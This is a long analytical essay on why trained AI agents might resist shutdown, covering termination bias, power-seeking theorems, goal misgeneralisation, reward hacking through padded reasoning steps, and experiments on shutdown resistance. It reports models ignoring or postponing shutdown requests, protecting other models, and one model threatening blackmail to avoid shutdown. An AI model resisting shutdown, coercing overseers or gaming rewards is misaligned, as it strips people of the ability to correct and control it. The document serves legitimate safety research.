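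Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long run can make the loss arbitrarily large. The proportion lost is limited, however. An agent that chooses evenly between two possible lengths and collects everything it can still gets at least half of the maximum. With ten lengths, and nearly all the coins in the longest run, it would get only about a tenth.

Thornley and colleagues chose their measure of usefulness deliberately, because if it were the total value of the coins, a fully useful agent would have to prefer the longer run, which is the preference they are trying to remove. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues also accept that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. He reads this as a compromise in which they give up some competence to get the shutdown behaviour they want.

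Thornley and colleagues describe their method's drawback as small, referring to the extra training it takes, whereas Thorstad is referring to the coins that a perfectly trained agent leaves behind. Both can be right. The improvements on the test grids don't settle the disagreement, since they are assessed with the same measure of usefulness.

The argument about deployment offers a partial reply. Neutral agents outside the grid could still work as well as possible in whatever time they have, if they refuse to give anything up for a different length and don't pick a length at random. They could also prefer to finish a task sooner, which Thornley and colleagues say ordinary discounting can produce. The loss would then come mainly when running longer is worth a sacrifice. For instance, a delivery robot might have to spend a minute recharging to finish its round. If a flat battery counts as a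 shutdown, a strictly neutral robot would have no reason to spend that minute just to keep running, although its owner would want it to.

Such a loss may be worth accepting if agents are likely to resist shutdown without this training, but Thorstad thinks the usual arguments don't prove that they are.

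## Arguments about whether the habit carries over to shutdown

An operator can switch off an agent long after its training is over. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* links this case to ordinary episodes. As an example of shutdown avoidance, the paper gives an agent trained in an open-ended game, which will probably avoid actions that end the game because it can't affect its reward afterwards. The step from that game to a real off-switch needs four premises:

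1. Endings cost the agent reward during training, and its actions affected when they came.
2. The agent learned a general response to signs of an ending, as well as responses to particular hazards.
3. A real shutdown shows similar signs.
4. Later training did not remove the response.

The inference needs all four. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 41% chance. (An agent might also avoid shutdown for some unrelated reason, so a broken chain doesn't prove that it is easy to switch off.)

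The premise that agents lost reward when training episodes ended early is the easiest to check. Researchers can look at the reward formula, how the software recorded endings, and whether longer runs earned more. The premise is false for many agents. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, and agents with negative rewards often learn to end episodes early. The other premises concern what a network does outside its training, which is much harder to establish.

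### Shutdown after the rewards are in

The most serious objection is that a shutdown after training cannot affect the rewards used in training. Training collects some runs, calculates their rewards and updates the policy. If the operator switches the machine off after the last update, two policies that differ only in how they respond to the switch-off will have earned the same reward, so training cannot have favoured either. The REINFORCE update, for example, has a term for each action taken during a run, so a shutdown outside the runs contributes nothing to it. In the off-switch gridworld, by contrast, the interruption happened inside an episode and lowered its return.

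I think the objection is correct about direct pressure from training, but it applies equally to accepting shutdown, which training didn't reward either. The agent's response to shutdown has to come from something it learned for other reasons.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a trait can spread without being directly rewarded. In its simplest experiment, researchers trained a small table of action probabilities with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same prompt. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Some actions also had a trait that was not part of the reward formula. The trait became more common when it tended to go with high quality and rarer when it tended to go with low quality. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change.

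Nothing an agent does during training displays resistance to being switched off afterward, so training can encourage that resistance only as part of a broader tendency that does show up in training, such as a general response to signs that something is ending.

A trained response might carry over to shutdown only in part. Suppose a policy decides whether to take evasive action by adding up weights for the features it detects. In training, the only hazard is a crumbling floor, and a warning light always comes on first. Each time evasion succeeds, the update raises the weights for the floor and the light by the same amount. A shutdown that comes with the light but no crumbling floor then triggers half of the trained response.

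With five different hazards that share the light, the light's weight grows in all five cases, while each hazard's own weight grows in only one. The light now accounts for five sixths of the response to any hazard. That share carries over to a shutdown that comes with the light, and none of the response carries over to a shutdown without it. Real networks are much less simple, but the example shows why carryover depends on the variety of endings in training and on what a shutdown looks like to the agent.

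### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known early evidence that a trained behaviour can persist when it no longer earns a reward comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something the designers didn't intend.

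A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that a score can easily hide the problem. Its standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent, which would run right past a coin, may have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points just by avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, rather than by looking for coins. Shutdown tests also need a baseline, because an agent may delay a shutdown merely by carrying on with what it was doing.

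The moved-coin result partly answers the timing objection. The agent kept running right in the new levels because it had learned to in training, even though doing so earned no extra reward. But the result is weak evidence about shutdown, because the new levels looked almost the same as the old ones and the behaviour that carried over had nothing to do with episodes ending.

Variety in training also reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more of their training levels had it in a random place. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the 2023 paper, an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without reward information from them, went back for coins that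 the standard agent missed. A modest amount of the right experience may therefore stop an unwanted habit from spreading. For shutdown, that might mean including endings in training that share the usual warning signs but don't reduce the agent's reward.

### What a shutdown looks like to the agent

A sudden power cut gives an agent no advance sign that could trigger a learned response. A shutdown is more likely to trigger one if something signals it beforehand, such as a person walking towards the machine or a message announcing the stop.

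To resist shutdown, the agent also needs an action that can prevent it. A hopper can only apply torques to its joints, which can't stop an operator at a keyboard. An agent that had learned to stop people from reaching a switch might be able to prevent shutdown, as might one with general-purpose tools, such as the ability to edit files.

Researchers could test whether agents treat shutdown like the end of an episode by announcing a shutdown to some agents and an equally unfamiliar but harmless event to others, with both groups given the same means of interfering. If the first group interfered more, that would suggest the agents had connected shutdown with episode endings. Researchers could also check whether the same internal activity precedes a familiar episode ending and an announced shutdown, and whether suppressing that activity weakens both responses.

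### Whether later training would remove it

Many agents, language models especially, go through several stages of training, and a later stage might undo a habit from an earlier one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how strongly one batch of GRPO training pushes a behaviour up or down:

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar A.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, $\bar A$ is their average advantage over the other attempts, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training set-up. Suppose later training penalises a habit of dodging shutdown. If the habit appears in 10% of attempts, the push against it is a hundred times as strong as at 0.1%, for the same $\bar A$. If it never appears, there is no direct push. Long training on tasks without anything like a shutdown could therefore leave the habit unchanged, although changes made for other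 reasons might accidentally weaken or strengthen it.

The report found that this combination of starting frequency and advantage predicted how behaviours changed during reinforcement learning better than starting frequency alone did. The frequency of some alignment-relevant behaviours changed greatly.

Later training can also change behaviour in situations it didn't cover. In 2026 OpenAI mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning on beneficial traits into a model's ordinary training. The model improved in domains outside that training and became harder to steer towards harmful behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, the traits included corrigibility, or openness to correction, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured things such as deception, flattery and health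 advice, so they are only indirect evidence about shutdown. They make it plausible that a little training on accepting correction has broad effects. By the same logic, a little training that favours survival might also have broader effects than anyone intended.

The direct check is to test one agent before and after the later training, using warning signs that the later training left out.

### Counting the goals that fit the training

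There is a separate, more mathematical argument that trained agents will avoid shutdown, even if the ending of an episode never lost them reward in training. It rests on a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains. Models of an agent's choices often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so an agent that enters it gives up every other option. For most reward functions, at least one of those options is better than shutdown.

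Training doesn't select reward functions at random, however, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit the training. They assume that the agent learns some reward function, possibly different from the one its designers used. The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the agent chose the best action in every state it visited during training. In CoinRun, this set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any function in the set.

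The agent then arrives in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead elsewhere. During training, it never visited any of the states it can reach from there. Swapping the rewards of two such states does not change its behaviour in training, so both versions of the reward function are in the set and are equally likely.

As a small example, suppose the agent can shut down or go to one of two rooms, A and B, and stay there for good. Shutdown gives its reward once, while a room gives its reward at every step. At $\gamma=0.9$, a room is worth ten times its reward. (The first move delays all three options by the same amount, so we can ignore it.) Say the three unseen rewards are 30, 2 and 1, in some order. There are six orders, two for each row of this table:

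| Reward for shutdown | Reward in the better room | Value of shutdown | Value of the better room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 30 | 20 | shut down |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 300 | go to the room |
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 300 | go to the room |

The agent avoids shutdown in four of the six orders. For every order that favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with room A's gives an order that favours avoiding it, and swapping with room B's gives another. In general, with $n$ suitable places to go, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, so with nine rooms the share is at least 90%. If the rewards are closer together, at 3, 2 and 1, the agent avoids shutdown in all six orders.

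A place is suitable if the agent can return to it often enough for the discounted visits to add up to more than one. For example, if the agent needs three steps to reach a place and four to return each time, $\gamma$ has to be above about 0.79.

The result holds only if rewards are never negative. With rewards of −30, −2 and −1, the agent prefers shutdown in four of the six orders, because staying in a room multiplies a loss by ten. This is again termination bias, which arises because the model counts shutdown's reward only once, with nothing afterwards. If shutdown gave its reward at every step, as the rooms do, the agent would prefer whichever of the three had the highest reward, and so would avoid shutdown in two thirds of the orders whether the rewards were positive or negative. The minimum of $n/(n+1)$ therefore reflects the number of alternatives, and the zero after termination can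 raise the proportion above it when rewards are positive.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and call for research on how likely those assumptions are to hold. The equal-likelihood assumption has drawn the most criticism.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad asks us to imagine coming across somebody's unattended pet albino snake. A decent person who has never faced this situation would still walk away rather than steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children, because they have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. If every goal that fits past experience were equally likely, we would expect a theft about half the time. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. An agent might similarly infer from related cases that it should honour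 a shutdown request, especially an urgent and well-justified one.

The objection seems right about equal likelihood. Any reasonably strong generalisation from training affects the odds much more than the count of reward functions does. In the example with two rooms, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of avoiding shutdown. Suppose training makes each order that favours shutdown 50 times as likely as either of its swapped versions. The odds become 50 to 2 in favour of shutting down, and the chance of avoidance drops from 67% to about 4%. If training leans the other way by the same factor, the chance of avoidance rises to 99%.

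But this leaves open whether training makes an agent more likely to accept shutdown or to resist it. The person in Thorstad's example had learned good lessons from similar cases. An agent whose closest experience is a thousand endings that reduced its reward has learned a different lesson, and the better it generalises, the more widely it may apply that lesson. Thorstad's point therefore weakens the theorem but not the argument from habit, which relies on the same kind of generalisation. He does see some merit in a related concern, that current training includes little experience of shutdown requests and that adding more would improve safety.

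He also discusses a 2024 theorem by Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. The theorem makes six assumptions, including that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent the press. For example, suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth 4. If the button is pressed 50% of the time when the agent leaves it alone and 10% of the time when the agent interferes, leaving it alone is worth 7 and interfering is worth 9.4.

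Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the expected value of staying on, because it is evidence that something may go badly wrong. If the request convinces the agent that staying on carries a 1% chance of a disaster worth −1,000, staying on is worth −0.1, and the agent should shut itself down. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also value compliance in itself. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

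This works for an agent that counts the disaster as bad and trusts the person making the request. Thorstad acknowledges that defenders of the theorem could argue that agents will lack such concerns, but he wants to see that argument. He makes a similar complaint about the informal argument that survival helps with almost any goal. An agent may have several goals, and respect for human preferences could be one that conflicts with survival.

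He disputes only the claim that it is difficult to build competent agents that will shut down when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. A reader could accept his whole argument and still expect some agents to avoid being switched off in ordinary use.

### A habit without a goal

The theorems by Krakovna and Kramar and by Thornley describe agents that compare outcomes, but the argument from habit doesn't depend on comparison or a learned reward function. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) describes a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions and that certain contexts can activate, such as "if there is trash in front of me, grab it". Training can increase or reduce a pattern's influence. A survival habit would be a cognitive pattern in which signs of an ending activate behavior that previously postponed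 endings.

Researchers could test the two accounts by offering an agent a larger reward for shutting down than for continuing, making sure it can tell which reward is larger, and observing how it responds to the warning sign. An agent that acts to gain future reward should stop resisting, while one with only a habit should still react to the sign.

### Which strategies varied training favours

The variety of training tasks may affect whether training produces one broad habit or a collection of narrow ones. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, in order to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

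An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, makes one such argument precise: that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model works out what will score well and does that, which is a general strategy it can use on any task. On each task $i$, the model's expected reward is

$$R_i=p_i\,g_i+(1-p_i)\,\ell_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that it uses the general strategy, $g_i$ is its average reward when it does, and $\ell_i$ is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. If what the model learns about the general strategy carries over between tasks, and the specific skills don't, each new task strengthens the same strategy. A strategy that starts out very rare can still win if there are enough different tasks, and the rarer it is, the more tasks it needs. In the version with more realistic differences between tasks, the general strategy has to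 earn more on average and carry over at least as well as the specific skills do. A footnote suggests that the same analysis could apply to seeking power as a means to other ends. The post warns against taking the details too seriously, since the model sorts every attempt into just two classes, for example.

Avoiding endings meets these conditions only in part. Suppose an agent trains on ten tasks and can prolong each by ten steps. Each extra step gives +1 in six of the tasks and −2 in the other four. Always prolonging the episode then changes the reward by an average of −2 per task, so it earns less than a policy that takes the task into account. A varied set of tasks is likely to include some where finishing quickly is best. Avoiding endings is also unlikely to carry over well between a task that ends with a fall and one that ends in lava, because the warning signs and useful actions have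 little in common.

Avoiding interruption until the task is done is a better candidate for a habit that carries over to shutdown. It helps in most tasks that reward completion, as long as interruptions happen during training and the agent can affect them. If training includes no interruptions, avoiding them earns no advantage, and the timing objection applies again.

Reward-seeking fits the conditions more easily, but it doesn't always imply avoiding shutdown. A model that seeks only a high score on its current task loses nothing if someone switches it off after the scoring. A reward-seeking model would have a reason to resist shutdown at that point only if it expected to earn more reward later.

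The evidence that training produces even this strategy is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and that some other authority, such as users or the law, favored another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

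## Language models: how training ends their episodes, and what shutdown tests find

Language models also train in episodes, most of which give no reward until the end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The state is the prompt plus the model's output so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The model then receives a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The discount factor is commonly 1, so a correct answer has the same return whether it took 50 tokens or 5,000. This creates a completion incentive but no automatic bonus for length.

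### Reward for a finished job

Agents that use software tools work in turns, but their rewards often follow the same pattern. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on everyday jobs across several apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and switching off the other alarms. An attempt ends when the agent declares the job complete or runs out of turns. Standard training gives the attempt a reward of 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. An agent that moves the alarm but leaves one of the others on therefore earns 0, the same as an agent that only reads the list of alarms.

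An agent that an operator stopped halfway would presumably get a reward of 0 as well. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, could then teach the agent to avoid being stopped. Suppose an operator tries to stop all eight attempts at a task, but two of them get around the stop and finish. The average reward is 0.25. After the usual scaling, those two have an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6, so training makes whatever the two did more likely. If the operator stops all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. But the setup that Yang and colleagues describe has no operator, and only the model's own end marker or the length limit can end an episode.

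The length limit comes from outside the task, so one would expect reaching it to count as a truncation. But most current methods keep no value estimate to bootstrap from, so they must score a cut-off answer as it stands. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, penalised cut-off answers by default, and warns that this can punish sound reasoning merely for its length. One of its remedies leaves such answers out of the update, and the other increases the penalty gradually as an answer nears the limit. With a limit of 20,000 tokens and a penalty zone covering the last 4,000, for example, an answer of 18,000 tokens would lose 0.5 and one over the limit would lose 1.

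Some researchers also discount the final reward, which favours finishing sooner. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports much shorter answers to maths problems with no loss of accuracy, and notes that a small penalty per step would have an equivalent effect. Discounting may hurt agents on long tasks. At a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, success on the tenth turn is worth 0.63 of its full value at the start, and success on the fortieth only 0.14. Ma and colleagues found that discounting shortened their agents' attempts and caused the agents to fail more of the hard tasks. Their largest model completed 57% of the standard test tasks when trained with one method that used this discount factor, against 75% with ordinary GRPO.

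### Reward for every step

A single reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped. Researchers have therefore trained a second network, a process reward model, to score each step of a model's reasoning. If the scores are positive and training adds them up, the implicit survival bonus returns, because each additional step adds reward.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, encountered this with a small Qwen model and a set of competition maths problems. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. It then wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole answer had a return of about 146, and since no step can score more than 1, it must have contained well over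 a hundred steps. In the main experiments a correct answer earned 5, so 42 empty steps at 0.12 each would have earned slightly more.

| Training reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Correctness only | 30.6% |
| Correctness plus step scores | 11.2% |
| The same, with Clip | 30.3% |
| The same, with Delta | 30.7% |
| The same, with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, and the model got worse after that.

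Clip and Delta are Gao and colleagues' remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $r_k$ and caps the result at zero,

$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\;0),$$

so a good step earns nothing and a poor one costs something. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The sum then collapses,

$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+r_{K-1}=r_1,$$

where $K$ is the number of steps and the last one earns only the reward for correctness. However long the answer is, the step scores add up to the score of the first step. More obvious remedies worked less well. When Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with repeated or meaningless steps, a fixed penalty per step or an adjustment for length could still rank the padded version higher.

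The progress reward in *ProCredit* relies on the same cancellation. After every turn, the software reruns the checks that decide success and rewards the agent for the change in the share of checks passed. A turn that only looks something up gets no reward, and a turn that undoes earlier work gets a negative one. Doing and undoing the same work therefore gains nothing, much as with potential-based rewards. The smallest model completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks with this reward and 66.3% with GRPO.

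Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum, so that the worst remaining step sets the return. If an answer's steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, adding two filler steps at 0.9 raises the sum from 2.0 to 3.8 but leaves the minimum at 0.3. In their experiments, training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. The model had learned to write high-scoring steps of thinking about the problem without going on to solve it. By update 80, its average over five maths benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, the average rose to 49.3, or to 53.3 when the researchers also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems.

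Their remedy delayed the exploitation of the scores but did not end it. After 270 updates on step scores alone, the model's correctness dropped sharply while its scores kept rising. It had learned to reply with "Thank you" or with nothing. Cheng and colleagues blame the scoring network, which rates each step without information about whether anything follows. The minimum may have contributed, since a further step can lower it but never raise it, which makes a short, harmless reply the safest. This incentive to give short answers resembles termination bias. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, likewise reports that models trained on maths have exploited scores by writing many unnecessary steps or extremely few.

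These models prolonged their episodes by writing more, but nobody was trying to stop them, so their behavior does not show how they would respond to an interruption.

### A shutdown during a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested that directly, in work first released in 2025 and published in 2026 as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. According to Thorstad's description of the procedure, thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in total.

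Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers spelled out that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. When they gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2%. (*Existential Indifference* gives a peak of 97% under explicit instructions not to interfere, presumably from another version of the prompt.)

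Schlatter and colleagues attribute the resistance to the unfinished task. Thorstad finds the resistance unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete the task and given them no reason to think the shutdown did anything except interrupt it.

He also cites a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. When they explained that the way to comply was to keep requesting the next problem, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It stayed at zero when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been protecting themselves, that message should have made them resist more.

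Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 2% of the time under the strongest of Schlatter and colleagues' instructions, which suggests that a clear order of priority doesn't always eliminate the behaviour. But the two sets of results are compatible. If the unfinished task causes the resistance, telling the model whether the task or the shutdown comes first should weaken it, and both groups found that it did.

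Thorstad adds that the test involved no significant harm, that it was one task in one study, and that the problem lay mainly with Grok 4. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair for trials in which the models were instructed to comply, but without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did.

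The results can be explained equally well by an incentive to complete tasks, learned in training, or by a model without that incentive giving priority to the wrong one of two instructions. They are evidence against a strong general habit of avoiding shutdown, at least in o3 and GPT-5, because a single instruction nearly eliminated the behaviour in those models.

### Shutdown requests in ordinary work

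*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether resistance also occurs in more ordinary jobs. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a random point, inserted a shutdown request and let a model reply. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (developers' real conversations with coding agents). There were 63,000 tests in all, covering 50 tasks or sessions from each source, seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions.

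The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In an earlier round on the two benchmarks, the models could not check a request. The table gives the percentage of non-compliant replies.

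| Model | SWE-bench, check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
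| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

Empty or malformed replies counted as neither stopping nor non-compliance, so a model with a low non-compliance rate didn't necessarily stop in all the other cases. On Terminal-Bench, such replies made up 20% of DeepSeek's total and 6% of Fable 5's. Some of the non-compliance may also have been a misunderstanding. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies with a labelled reason, the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but chose the command for postponing.

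Without a signature check, the model neither stopped nor registered a refusal or postponement in 77% of the non-compliant replies. It usually kept working. A monitor that checked only for explicit refusals would have missed these replies.

However, ignoring an unverified order is sometimes right. Biyani and colleagues also hid shutdown requests in files and database results that the agent read, where an outsider might have planted them. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests, Grok for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Qwen and Fable 5 had also been among the most likely to ignore unverified requests on Terminal-Bench, so some of their resistance there may have been caution about fake orders.

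A separate model sorted the non-compliant replies from the main tests by the reason they gave, in per cent:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop, but postpones | 1.8 | 0 | 18.5 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
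| Anything else | 12.0 | 10.1 | 17.8 |

Models sometimes failed to comply even after the software had confirmed that the request's signature was genuine. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and still postponed it, because it had completed its fix but not yet submitted it. Kimi also treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to apply a fix quickly.

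Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are weak evidence about causes. The labels record what a model wrote, and half of the SWE-bench replies gave no reason.

### Early or late in the task

A per-step bonus should produce the most resistance early in a task, and a completion incentive should produce the most just before the end, so the timing of non-compliance is another clue. Biyani and colleagues noted how far through each recording the request arrived. The table shows the percentage of non-compliant replies for six of their ten intervals. I calculated the fifth column by leaving out replies in which the model called the request suspicious.

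| Position in recording | SWE-bench, all | SWE-bench, DeepSeek | Terminal-Bench, all | Terminal-Bench, less suspicion | Terminal-Bench, Qwen | Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 21.6 | 1.0 |
| 20–30% | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 6.1 |
| 40–50% | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| 50–60% | 0.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 10.7 |
| 70–80% | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 10.1 |
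| 90–100% | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 8.7 |

On SWE-bench the non-compliance rate rises, though unevenly, which fits a completion incentive better than a per-step bonus. The claim that the work was nearly finished also appeared more often towards the end. But the numbers are small, with about 7 non-compliant replies out of 2,100 in the first tenth and about 25 in the last, and DeepSeek accounts for 13 of the extra 18.

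On Terminal-Bench, the overall non-compliance rate stays around 4% until past the middle and then falls. A per-step bonus would be expected to produce a fall, but most of the early non-compliance came from suspicion of the request, which neither prediction covers. Qwen's rate dropped from 21.6% to 2.9% largely because it stopped calling the request suspicious. When replies that did so are excluded, the overall rate triples by the middle and then drops by about half. DeepSeek's rate also rises steeply, and stays fairly high.

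A completion incentive could explain the first half of the Terminal-Bench pattern, but its simplest version doesn't explain the later fall. Position here means the share of recorded messages, which may differ a lot from the share of work done. Some recordings may end with the job complete and others with the agent stuck, and either way the agent would lose little by stopping. On SWE-chat, the rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% throughout.

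Different training rewards would also lead to different predictions. Under the progress reward in *ProCredit*, an agent earns 1 for success plus up to 0.5 for passing checks, and it keeps the credit it has earned if it has to stop. An agent certain to succeed would lose 1.5 if stopped at the start, but little more than 1 if stopped just before the last check. The loss would shrink over time even though the agent earned nothing for lasting longer.

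Biyani and colleagues did not study how the seven models were trained, so the comparison with the two predictions is only suggestive. A model with no learned incentive could also be more likely to continue when it was nearly done, because it was following an instruction to finish the job.

### Other explanations

A conflict between instructions explains much of the evidence, including the sharp fall in resistance in the maths test when the instructions became clearer. The six wordings of the shutdown request in *ShutdownMod* provide a further check. Non-compliance was lowest in all three settings (0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3%) when the agent was told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes. When the agent was told of a scheduled shutdown and given no reason, the rates were 1.0%, 6.4% and 1.2%. This difference fits an agent trying to finish its task better than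 one avoiding shutdown itself, which would have no reason to treat the two requests differently. However, the wordings also differ in other ways, and in the round without signature checks, a request from a human overseer had the lowest rates instead.

This doesn't separate a completion incentive learned in training from obedience to the current instruction, since cancelling the task would weaken both.

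Suspicion is well supported as an explanation on Terminal-Bench. Of the non-compliant replies to a message about a production incident, 71% questioned whether the message was genuine. Qwen's rate there fell from 47.5% to 11.7% when Biyani and colleagues added the signature check. Their protocol also named a trusted operator and listed the possible replies in advance, so the check may not account for the whole drop. Suspicion also doesn't explain well why a model would confirm a request and then carry on.

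Models might also be imitating people. Their training text includes many characters who don't want to die and workers who want to finish what they started. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on single replies rewritten so that an AI argued for its own continued operation. One reply to "Are you alive?", for example, explained that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The models were then tested in 36 conversations about topics such as shutdown, replacement and migration, and training on the rewritten replies produced the strongest self-preservation. Text can therefore teach this behaviour without any reward for lasting longer, though it is harder to say how much of it ordinary training text teaches.

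Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned this from human data, since people protect their families and even strangers. Episode endings are an unlikely explanation for it, because another model's shutdown doesn't end the agent's own episode. (It could still matter if the agent needed the other model's help to finish.)

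*Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues in which no unfinished task could explain a model's preference for staying on. The model decides on a software upgrade, once as the system already in use and once as its possible replacement. It counts as biased if it invents costs of switching in the first role and dismisses equivalent costs in the second. Imitation or a more general survival incentive could produce this bias.

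The last possibility is that models recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Thorstad recounts an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The plot is so obvious that the model may have been continuing a story.

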